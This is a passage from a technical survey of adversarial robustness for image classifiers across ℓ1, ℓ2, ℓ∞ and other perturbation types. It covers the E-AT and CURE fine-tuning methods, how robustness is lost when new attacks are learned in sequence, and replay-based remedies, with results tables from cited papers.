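where d = 3,072. This is less than half the ℓ2 radius the defender wants to cover.

Linear classifiers have a stronger guarantee. If a linear classifier withstands every perturbation in both balls, it also withstands every perturbation in their convex hull, including those that lie in neither ball. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of a point in one ball and a point in the other. Adding a perturbation δ to an image changes a linear score by w·δ, where w is the vector of weights, so a weighted average of two perturbations changes the score by the same weighted average of their two changes. If neither change is large enough to flip the answer, their average isn't either.

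The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius

ε₂ = ε₁ / √( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α² )

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. On CIFAR-10, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. The paper prints 0.6178, which appears to be a slip in the arithmetic. Either value is above 0.5, so the conclusion is the same.

A linear classifier with 382 weights of 1, one weight of 0.5 and the rest zero shows where 0.614 comes from. An ℓ1 attack of radius 12 can change the classifier's score by at most 12, by putting all the change into inputs with weight 1. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 can change the score by at most 8/255 times 382.5, the sum of the weights, which is also 12. An ℓ2 attack of radius r can change it by at most r times the length of the weight vector, or 19.55r, which equals 12 when r is 0.614.

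No linear classifier that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can do much worse against an ℓ2 attack. Let m be the change in score that flips the classifier's answer. If it withstands the ℓ1 attack, its largest absolute weight is at most m/ε₁, and if it withstands the ℓ∞ attack, its absolute weights add up to at most m/ε∞. The squared length of the weight vector never exceeds the product of its largest absolute weight and the sum of its absolute weights, so an ℓ2 attack needs a radius of at least √(ε₁ε∞), or 0.6136. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein used an ℓ1 radius of 255 and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, which gives √4 = 2, the ℓ2 radius they tested.

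### Does the argument hold for deep networks?

Croce and Hein have no proof for deep networks. They conjecture that the result holds approximately because common networks are piecewise linear, although an attack can easily cross from one linear piece to another.

To test this, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii, ranging from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. All the pairs had the same product, so the ℓ2 robustness predicted from the convex hull was the same for each, while the radius guaranteed by the union alone more than tripled across the pairs. The networks' accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size was similar for every pair, as predicted.

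They also trained networks on whichever of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks raised the loss most. The ℓ2 attack almost never did, which suggests that training on it directly would add little.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the hull argument predicts robustness up to an ℓ2 radius of about 1.7, but the test used a radius of 2. E-AT averaged 56.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for a method that also trained on ℓ2 attacks. E-AT's union accuracy was also lower.

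However, high accuracy against ℓ2 attacks is weak evidence for the hull. ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on only ℓ1 or only ℓ∞ attacks had 64.9% and 59.7% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, although for linear classifiers such training would guarantee ℓ2 radii of only 0.217 and 0.031. The network trained from scratch with E-AT reached 66.4%, so most of its ℓ2 robustness may have another cause. The test with different pairs of radii is more informative because it compares two competing predictions.

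### The E-AT algorithm

E-AT trains each batch of images on one norm:

1. It chooses the ℓ1 attack with probability e₁/(e₁ + e∞) and the ℓ∞ attack otherwise. Here e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the share of training images that the network gets wrong under each attack.
2. It searches for the worst alteration in the chosen ball. On CIFAR-10, this takes ten steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD.
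3. It trains the network on the altered images and updates the running average for the chosen norm.

The averages start afresh each epoch and need no extra attacks, because E-AT computes them from batches it has already attacked.

Under the sampling rule, E-AT trains more often on the attack the network handles worse. For example, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had 48.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 7.7% against ℓ1 attacks. If its accuracies on the training images were similar to these, E-AT would choose ℓ1 for about 64% of batches at first. Once the two accuracies were nearly equal, it would choose each norm about half the time.

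The rule makes little difference. Choosing between the two norms with equal probability gave the same average union accuracy as the rule for the ℓ∞-trained network, 0.5 points less for the ℓ2-trained network, and 0.7 points less for the ℓ1-trained network. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

### Cost and accuracy compared with earlier methods

Croce and Hein compared E-AT with four earlier ways of training on all three norms:

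- MAX runs all three attacks on each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- AVG runs all three attacks and trains on the sum of their losses.
- MSD, or multi steepest descent, runs one search. At each step it tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.
- SAT, or stochastic adversarial training, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

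They used each method to fine-tune the same ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs on CIFAR-10. The accuracies in the table are percentages, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned networks. The time in the first row is for ordinary ℓ∞ training.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
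| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

E-AT matched MAX's union accuracy in about a third of the time. MSD scored 0.4 points higher than E-AT, which is within the variation between runs, but took almost twice as long. E-AT is as fast as SAT and scored 1.2 points higher because it leaves out the ℓ2 attack and trains more on the other two.

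All five methods improved union accuracy by at least 32 points, so fine-tuning mattered far more than the choice of method. E-AT didn't always match the slower methods. When the starting network had been trained on ℓ1 attacks, E-AT reached 40.3%, while MAX and MSD both reached 41.5%.

Fine-tuning saves much more time when compared with training from scratch. Training a ResNet-18 from random weights with MAX for 80 epochs gave 44.0% union accuracy. At 466 seconds per epoch, that takes more than ten hours on one GPU, while three epochs of E-AT take eight minutes. This excludes the original ℓ∞ training, which a defender updating a released model has already done.

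Longer fine-tuning closes most of the remaining gap. In one run, union accuracy rose from 41.2% after three epochs to 43.2% after 15, and clean accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.6%.

### Larger networks and ImageNet

Because E-AT needs few epochs, Croce and Hein could apply it to networks that would take a lot of compute to train from scratch on several norms. The table shows percent accuracy before and after fine-tuning for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network with 70 layers, and XCiT-S is a small vision transformer.

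| Data and network | First trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | ℓ2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
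| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

Each network became much more robust to the attacks it had been weakest against. The networks first trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost 2.5 to 11.3 points against those attacks, even though E-AT continued to train on them. On ImageNet, clean accuracy also fell, from 72.8% to 68.0% for XCiT-S.

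The 51.2% result for WRN-70-16 was the highest union accuracy known to Croce and Hein at the time. Part of it comes from a strong starting model, which had trained on images beyond the standard CIFAR-10 set, and the fine-tuning used extra images too. The large CIFAR-10 networks were evaluated on 1,000 test images, so accuracies near 50% have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.5-point difference between the two fine-tuned WRN-70-16 networks is therefore too small to show which starting norm is better.

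A few epochs can still take a long time. With the extra images, one epoch of adversarial training for WRN-70-16 took over 10,000 seconds, so three epochs would take more than eight hours. One epoch of E-AT on ImageNet took about 13.5 hours, because the ℓ1 search needed 15 steps to work well there. Either run would fit easily within a grace period of a week, but not a few hours.

### Fine-tuning on one new norm

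Croce and Hein also fine-tuned on a single new norm. Three epochs on ℓ1 attacks raised the ℓ∞-trained WRN-70-16's accuracy against those attacks from 8.1% to 70.2%, but almost halved its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. The best ℓ1 accuracy reported before then was 60.3%, from a much smaller network trained without extra images.

Fine-tuning the same WRN-70-16 on ℓ2 attacks for three epochs gave 80.0% accuracy against them, compared with 81.7% for a network of the same design trained on ℓ2 attacks from the start. Fine-tuning therefore recovered most of the benefit of specialized training.

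A model's initial robustness to a new attack doesn't necessarily predict how well it will adapt. The ℓ2-trained WRN-70-16 started with 34.6% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, more than four times the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained one. After fine-tuning on ℓ1, the ℓ2-trained network reached 68.9% and the ℓ∞-trained network reached 70.2%.

### Why a robust starting model matters

Croce and Hein tested whether E-AT could do the same for a ResNet-18 that had received only ordinary training and had no robustness to any of the three attacks. The results below are from single runs.

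| Starting network | E-AT epochs | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained | 0 | 83.7% | 7.7% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 3 | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 15 | 84.6% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training | 3 | 66.6% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary training | 15 | 76.0% | 40.0% |

After three epochs, the ordinary network had gained almost 30 points of union accuracy but lost nearly 28 points of clean accuracy. After 15 epochs, its union accuracy was almost as high as the ℓ∞-trained network's, but its clean accuracy was still 8.6 points lower. The ℓ∞-trained network had already learned robust features, so fine-tuning only had to extend this robustness to other norms. The ordinary network had to replace many of the features it relied on, which probably explains the fall in clean accuracy.

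The best starting norm depends on which attack is hardest to resist. On CIFAR-10, this is usually the ℓ∞ attack. ResNet-18 networks that started with ℓ∞ training averaged 42.2% union accuracy after three epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 40.3% for ℓ1 and 39.4% for ℓ2, even though the ℓ∞-trained network had the lowest union accuracy beforehand. On ImageNet, ℓ1 attacks were hardest, and the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some ℓ1 robustness, did slightly better than the ℓ∞-trained one.

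The starting model doesn't need to have been trained on an ℓp ball. E-AT raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with perceptual adversarial training from 27.7% to 42.3%, within about one percentage point of the ResNet-50s that started from ℓ∞ or ℓ2 adversarial training.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested the choice of starting model more broadly, fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks on each of six small image datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite photographs. All the fine-tuning used ℓ∞ attacks, with either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. The networks were then tested on clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. The study measured how well robustness carries over to attacks left out of fine-tuning, not how quickly a network learns a new attack.

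Networks with adversarial pretraining ranked in the top three places after five epochs of fine-tuning, and also when only the last layer was fine-tuned. With 50 epochs, however, the best of them ranked ninth. ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on a big labelled dataset, ranked first after fine-tuning with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over all the datasets and tests, compared with about 41% for the best network with five epochs.

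This fits Croce and Hein's results, where the ordinary network trailed in union accuracy by 11.4 points after three epochs and by 3.2 after 15. A robust starting model is most useful when the defender has little time. A defender with more time might do better with a larger or better pretrained network, even one that isn't robust at first.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in adversarial pretraining. Among adversarially pretrained networks, switching losses gave the best result on five of the six datasets. But if keeping the same loss were just as good, switching would still win on five or more of six datasets about 11% of the time. All these networks were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. TRADES did better overall anyway, so the result can't show whether switching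 itself helps.

### Fine-tuning with a guarantee

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so certified training aims for a network whose robustness a verification program can prove. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the program proves that no permitted alteration changes the network's correct answer. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

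*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) extended this approach to several norms with a set of methods called CURE. These methods use interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with a range and calculates the resulting ranges at every layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, the network classifies every input in the range correctly.

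The calculated ranges grow quickly from layer to layer, and training on the whole ball would make them too wide to be useful. CURE therefore searches the ball for an altered image with a high loss, then calculates the ranges for a small box around it. This makes training more effective but does not prove that the network is robust, so a separate program verifies the finished network.

CURE fine-tunes a network already certified for ℓ∞ by computing a loss for each of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and training on the larger one. It also adds a penalty called bound alignment. For images the network can already certify, this penalty encourages the gaps between the correct class and the others to be similar under both attacks. Jiang and colleagues adapted the idea from RAMP, a related method for adversarial training. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, adding bound alignment raised certified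 union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%.

The table shows results for a seven-layer convolutional network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified union accuracy. Union accuracy here covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although CURE trains only on ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | ℓ∞ certified training | After CURE fine-tuning | CURE from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.7%, 38.5% | 98.5%, 63.2% | 98.0%, 70.5% |
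| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2%, 60.3% | 78.0%, 59.7% | 76.0%, 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.8%, 3.5% | 40.2%, 29.3% | 49.5%, 26.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.3%, 12.9% | 28.1%, 16.6% | 29.7%, 22.4% |

Fine-tuning helped most on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, where it raised certified union accuracy by almost 26 points, above the result of training from scratch, but lowered clean accuracy by 11.6 points. At the smaller radius, the starting network had no gap between union and ℓ∞ accuracy for fine-tuning to close, because ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks caused no additional failures.

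The TinyImageNet results come from only 170 verified images, fewer than the dataset's 200 classes, so the 3.7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

CURE fine-tuning is also slower than E-AT. It takes a fifth as many epochs as training from scratch, or 36 epochs for CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. At about 390 seconds per epoch, this is around four hours, even for a small network.

These certified accuracies are not comparable with E-AT's results, because certified accuracy is proven and E-AT's accuracy was measured against attacks. The ℓ1 radii also differ. On CIFAR-10 at the larger ℓ∞ radius, CURE used an ℓ1 radius of 1, while E-AT used 12. Jiang and colleagues say that certification for ℓ1 is still slow and imprecise. Their ℓ2 training also loses precision because it represents part of a round ball with a box.

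### Attacks outside the ℓp balls

The convex-hull guarantee for linear classifiers covers only changes inside the hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, and many warps and colour changes lie outside it. Suppose that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel changes each of its 3,072 numbers by 0.05, and that a linear classifier's weights are all 1 or −1, with signs that match these changes. An ℓ1 attack can change the classifier's score by at most 12 and an ℓ∞ attack by at most 96.4, but the shift changes it by 153.6. If a change of 100 flips the answer, the classifier withstands both training attacks but fails on the shifted image. A colour change that adds 0.05 to every number in one colour channel can defeat a suitable classifier in the same way.

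Croce and Hein also measured how well multi-norm training protects against other attacks. They trained WRN-28-10 networks from scratch and tested them on eight attacks, including small patches, altered frames, snow, fog and JPEG changes. E-AT reached 15.9% union accuracy across all eight, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on one norm and 8.0% for one that used perceptual adversarial training.

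The gain varied widely between attacks. Against JPEG changes, E-AT had 38.7% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for the best single-norm network. Against the elastic attack, the only one of the eight that warps the image, E-AT had 58.6%, slightly less than the 59.4% from ℓ∞ training alone. Against fog, E-AT had 34.8%, well below the 47.3% of a network with no adversarial training. The test didn't include StAdv or Recolor.

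CURE had a similarly modest effect on geometric changes. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch with CURE raised average certified accuracy from 28.1% to 32.9% over three combinations of small rotations, shears, scalings and changes in contrast or brightness. These changes have only a few parameters, while StAdv can move each pixel by a different amount. A defender who needs to resist StAdv would therefore still have to include warps in fine-tuning.

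## How much earlier robustness is lost when a new attack is learned

Fine-tuning on warps can teach a released model to resist them, but it can also remove much of the robustness the model already had. To measure this loss, researchers run the old attack on the model before and after the update. If R_A(t) is the model's robust accuracy under attack A after update t, the forgetting of A between updates s and t is

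F_A(s, t) = R_A(s) − R_A(t)

A positive value means the model has become less robust to A. Update s is normally when the model learned A. The search must be equally strong in both tests, because a weaker search in the later test would understate the loss.

Forgetting also measures only the net change in robustness. Suppose an update makes a model vulnerable on 20 out of 100 images where it used to be robust, and robust on 20 others where it used to be vulnerable. Forgetting is then zero, although attacks now succeed on 20 images where they used to fail.

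### Four attacks in sequence

Dai and colleagues (2025) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it on StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor attacks in turn, for ten epochs each. In the runs below, each update used only the newest attack and no penalty, so nothing in the training objective preserved robustness to earlier attacks. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives union accuracy over the attacks learned so far.

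| Latest training attack | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
| Recolor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Learning StAdv lowered accuracy against the ℓ2 attack by 24.25 points. Some of this loss came from the network getting worse overall, as its accuracy on clean images also fell by ten points. But among the images it classified correctly when unaltered, the share it still classified correctly under the ℓ2 attack fell from 76% to 56%.

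The network then lost its new robustness to StAdv even faster. StAdv accuracy fell by 43.33 points when the network learned ℓ∞, and by another 7.24 when it learned Recolor. Together, these two updates removed 96% of the gain from the first update. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose by almost ten points, so a defender who measured only clean accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, by contrast, recovered to 70.53% when the network learned ℓ∞, although that update included no ℓ2 examples. The two threat models are closely related, and a WRN-28-10 trained only on ℓ∞ attacks has 59.36% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks. The fine-tuned network scored 11 points higher, so some effect of its original ℓ2 training probably survived the StAdv update. How much a model forgets therefore depends on how the new attack relates to the old ones, and a later update can restore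 robustness that an earlier one removed.

Learning a new attack can also reduce robustness to attacks the defender never trained against. The original network withstood ℓ∞ attacks on 28.41% of images, but on only 6.09% after learning StAdv.

After three updates and about seven and a half hours of fine-tuning, the network's accuracy against ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ attacks was back within 3.3 points of its original values, and only its accuracy against Recolor had clearly improved. Average accuracy over the four attacks rose from 36.28% to 42.26%, but an attacker who could choose among the four still succeeded on more than 97% of images.

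These figures may understate how much robustness is lost, because Dai and colleagues report each update at the epoch that did best on all the attacks known so far. A defender who chose the epoch using only the newest attack might keep a later one, when the model has forgotten more.

### Forgetting between norms

Forgetting can also be severe when both attacks are ordinary ℓp attacks. The table shows the percent accuracy of networks that Croce and Hein fine-tuned on a single new norm, measured against the norm each network had trained on first.

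| Data and network | First norm | Before | After ℓ∞ | After ℓ2 | After ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6 | – | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | ℓ2 | 81.7 | 73.5 | – | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 60.3 | 25.4 | 39.7 | – |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 41.7 | – | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 40.5 | 40.1 | – | 37.1 |

Training on ℓ1 attacks removed the most ℓ∞ robustness, and vice versa. ℓ2 robustness fell much less, as the convex-hull argument would suggest, because the ℓ2 ball lies between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. The ImageNet ResNet-50's ℓ2 robustness also held up better because the model was originally trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3 but tested with a radius of 2.

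A defender would like to know in advance when learning one attack will reduce robustness to another. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, propose picking the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes. For the usual CIFAR-10 radii they name ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which agrees with the table. However, by the standard volume formulas, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions has a far larger volume than an ℓ1 ball of radius 12, so the rule should have picked ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Volume also does not measure whether two balls extend in similar directions, and it is hard to apply to warps or colour changes. Dai and colleagues list a measure of similarity between attacks as an open problem.

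### Order effects

If every update favours the newest attack, the order of the attacks affects the final model. The WRN-70-16 network trained on ℓ∞ and then ℓ2 ended with 47.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 80.0% against ℓ2. The one trained in the reverse order ended with 58.5% against ℓ∞ and 73.5% against ℓ2. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lower figure in each pair, so finishing with ℓ∞, the harder attack, allows a higher union accuracy.

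Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, claim more generally that networks forget more when an easy attack follows a difficult one. Their difficult attack is PGD, with 40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their easy one is the single-step FGSM. Both search the same ℓ∞ ball, which has a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy after each kind of training, first against FGSM and then against PGD.

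| Data | FGSM, then PGD | PGD, then FGSM | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.48, 94.71 | 96.96, 2.56 | 96.72, 94.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.90, 35.21 | 60.24, 17.14 | 49.81, 42.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.08, 19.03 | 30.47, 20.89 | 35.27, 21.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained against FGSM last kept only 17.14% accuracy against PGD. Another network, trained against PGD right after ordinary training, had 45.52%, so the later FGSM training appears to have lowered accuracy against PGD by about 28 points. The drop on MNIST was larger.

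This is weak evidence about learning new attacks, because FGSM has the same threat model as the earlier PGD attack and searches the same perturbation ball less thoroughly.

Training on one-step attacks can also fail for reasons other than forgetting. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the single step that FGSM takes but not other perturbations in the ball. Its accuracy against FGSM rises while its accuracy against PGD drops suddenly, often to almost zero. This can happen in a network that has never trained on PGD and so has no robustness from PGD training to forget. Mądry and colleagues saw the same mismatch between FGSM and PGD accuracy when they trained networks from scratch on FGSM examples at large radii.

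The CIFAR-10 result looks like at least a partial collapse. The network trained on FGSM last was 10 points better against FGSM than the network trained on both attacks together, but 25 points worse against PGD. Real robustness within the ball would have helped against both. On MNIST, the gap in accuracy between the two attacks was over 94 points.

Ordinary forgetting may still have contributed. When Zhou and Hua trained on clean images after PGD examples, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.19%, even though clean images cannot cause this kind of collapse. The claimed order effect did not appear on CIFAR-100, one of the three datasets. Neither clean images nor FGSM examples did much harm there, and PGD accuracy was slightly higher when training ended with FGSM than when it ended with PGD.

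Two controls would help distinguish catastrophic overfitting from ordinary forgetting. The first is to train a network on FGSM from scratch and test it on PGD. If its accuracy also ended near 17%, the earlier PGD training would be irrelevant. The second is to measure PGD accuracy throughout the FGSM update, since catastrophic overfitting usually causes a sudden drop and ordinary forgetting is likely to be more gradual.

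Some of the figures also look wrong. After training on FGSM and then PGD, the CIFAR-10 network seems slightly less accurate against FGSM than against PGD, although ten-step PGD should find nearly every failure that one-step FGSM does. The same figure, 34.90%, also appears for FGSM accuracy after later training on clean images, which may be a copying error.

Another experiment varied the attack's radius, which changes the threat model. Accuracy against the strong attack was 39.35% when training ended with that attack, and 10.89% when training on the weak attack followed. The strong attack should have the larger radius, but the paper gives it 8/255 and the weak one 80/255. At least one of these values must be a mistake, so it is unclear how far apart the two threat models were.

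### Possible causes

**Conflicting gradients.** Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the loss under the old and new attacks with respect to the network's parameters. A small training step of size η on the new attack changes the old loss by about

−η · (g_old · g_new)

Learning the new attack raises the loss on the old one if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, making their dot product negative, and lowers it if they point in similar directions. This would explain why the ℓ∞ update restored ℓ2 robustness but removed StAdv robustness, though the gradient directions here are inferred from those same changes in robustness.

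Jiang and Singh provide indirect evidence. They compared, layer by layer, the parameter changes from an epoch of clean training with those from an epoch of adversarial training. In layers where the two changes pointed in similar directions, they added part of the clean change to the adversarial one. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 47.4% to 48.3%, with no loss on clean images. The result suggests that agreement between updates matters, but the experiment did not test how two attacks interact. A direct test would measure the dot product for many pairs of attacks before fine-tuning and check whether it predicts forgetting.

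A network may also lose robustness because its internal features change to fit the new attack's examples and no longer suit the old ones. Jiang and Singh describe this as a shift between distributions, since each attack produces a different collection of altered images. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 attacks and found that it lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch. They measured this loss on the CIFAR-10 training images, so poor generalization to new images cannot explain it.

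The same thing happened after one epoch of E-AT, which continues to train on ℓ∞ attacks. But after three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning, Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 had lost only 3.8 points of ℓ∞ accuracy on test images. Part of the early loss may therefore be temporary, perhaps because fine-tuning starts with large parameter changes and the network recovers as the changes get smaller.

Zhou and Hua plotted the network's features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. After ordinary sequential training, FGSM and PGD examples of the same class formed separate clusters. With their own method, which reduces forgetting, the clusters merged. They argue that forming new clusters makes the network forget the old ones. The maps are consistent with this, but t-SNE distorts distances, and the separation could equally be a result of forgetting. It could also mean that the network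 had learned to recognize the traces FGSM leaves.

Croce and Hein's results show that limited network capacity explains at most part of the loss. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility that a network is too small to resist both attacks, so that learning one must displace the other, and they suggest adding parameters during each update. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 on ℓ∞ attacks, its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.4%, and its ℓ∞ accuracy reached 44.2%. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on all three norms with MAX had 48.6% ℓ1 accuracy and 45.7% ℓ∞ accuracy. A network of this size can therefore match the fine-tuned network's ℓ∞ robustness and keep 23 more points of ℓ1 accuracy, though its accuracy on clean images is about two points lower.

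About two-thirds of the 35-point loss was therefore avoidable without a larger network. In this case, limited capacity or an incompatibility between the two attacks could explain at most the remaining 12 points. Size alone did not prevent forgetting, since the much larger WRN-70-16 lost 31.7 points of ℓ∞ accuracy when it learned ℓ1.

A WRN-28-10 trained from scratch on all four attacks in the sequence reached 37.44% union accuracy, compared with 2.49% for the one that learned them one after another. The network was therefore large enough to be much more robust than it was after sequential training, so a defender has reason to try replaying earlier attacks or adding a penalty before moving to a larger model.

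### New classes and tasks

Most research on forgetting studies a different problem, in which the model must learn new classes or tasks. The defender may then have kept only a few images of the old classes, so even a complete record of past attacks would not be enough to recreate the earlier training examples. When only the attack changes, the defender still has all the original images and labels and can run every known attack on them again.

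Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, attribute the loss of robustness mainly to this shortage of earlier images. They taught a ResNet-18 the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time and stored 2,000 earlier images. In the last stage, the network had 250 stored images for each old class and 5,000 images for each new one. They used adversarial training at every stage, but the network ended with 16.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein started from, which was trained on all the classes together, had 48.1% accuracy at the same radius under a similar test.

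Adversarial training can also make a network forget old classes faster. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 into a series of tasks and stored 200 earlier images. Forgetting, measured on clean accuracy, was 60.00 points with ordinary training and 80.58 with adversarial training. They attribute the difference to attacks on images from new classes, which raise the logits of other classes, including old ones. Cross-entropy pushes down each wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability, so training suppresses the old classes more strongly than it would with clean images.

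Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* that later tasks easily erase the robustness a network has gained on earlier data. They suggest the cause is a change in the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. An update can leave the output for an old image unchanged but make the output more sensitive to small changes in that image. The network then still classifies the clean image correctly, but an attacker needs a smaller alteration to fool it.

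## Replay, distillation and routing to preserve earlier robustness

The simplest way to keep a model robust to an old attack is replay, which means continuing to train against that attack. A defender who still has the training images and the attack code can regenerate the old examples during every update, which takes computing time but no extra storage.

Regenerated examples are also more useful than stored ones. An attack tunes each example to one set of weights, so an example from before an update may no longer fool the model, while a new search finds the model's current weaknesses. *COPA* (2026), a defence for language models against malicious instructions in the text they read, stores old attacks, so it rescores them at each new stage and trains most often on those the model handles worst.

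### Plain replay

Dai and colleagues (2025) tested replay on the same WRN-28-10 sequence of ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor attacks that had caused severe forgetting. One strategy sampled one known attack per batch, favouring those the network handled worse, as E-AT does. Another ran every known attack on each image and trained on the most damaging result. The table shows percent accuracy after all three updates and the total time the updates took.

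| Attacks used in each update | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 | 7.5 |
| One sampled per batch | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 7.0 |
| All, keeping the worst | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 18.1 |

Sampled replay raised union accuracy by 27 points and took no longer than training on the newest attack alone. The network still forgot some earlier robustness, with StAdv accuracy falling from 54.27% when it learned that attack to 44.81% two updates later. Running every attack limited this loss to about one point, but update time rose from 4.0 hours with two attacks to 5.6 with three and 8.5 with four.

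Replaying every attack came within 1.5 points of the 37.44% union accuracy that Dai and colleagues got by retraining from scratch on the worst of the four attacks. A more complicated method should therefore be more accurate than replay, take less time, or work when the defender cannot run the old attacks.

### RAMP: matching predictions under two attacks

Jiang and Singh designed RAMP for networks that must resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. It replays the old attack and also encourages the network to give the same answer under the old and new attacks. Suppose a network already resists attacks in norm q and must learn norm r. Each fine-tuning step works as follows:

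1. AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD searches both balls, giving two altered versions of every image. Let p_q and p_r be the network's class probabilities for them.
2. For each image, the method finds which version has the higher cross-entropy loss. The average of these losses is L_max.
3. It selects the images that the network still classifies correctly under the q attack. On these, it computes L_KL, the average of KL(p_q ‖ p_r).
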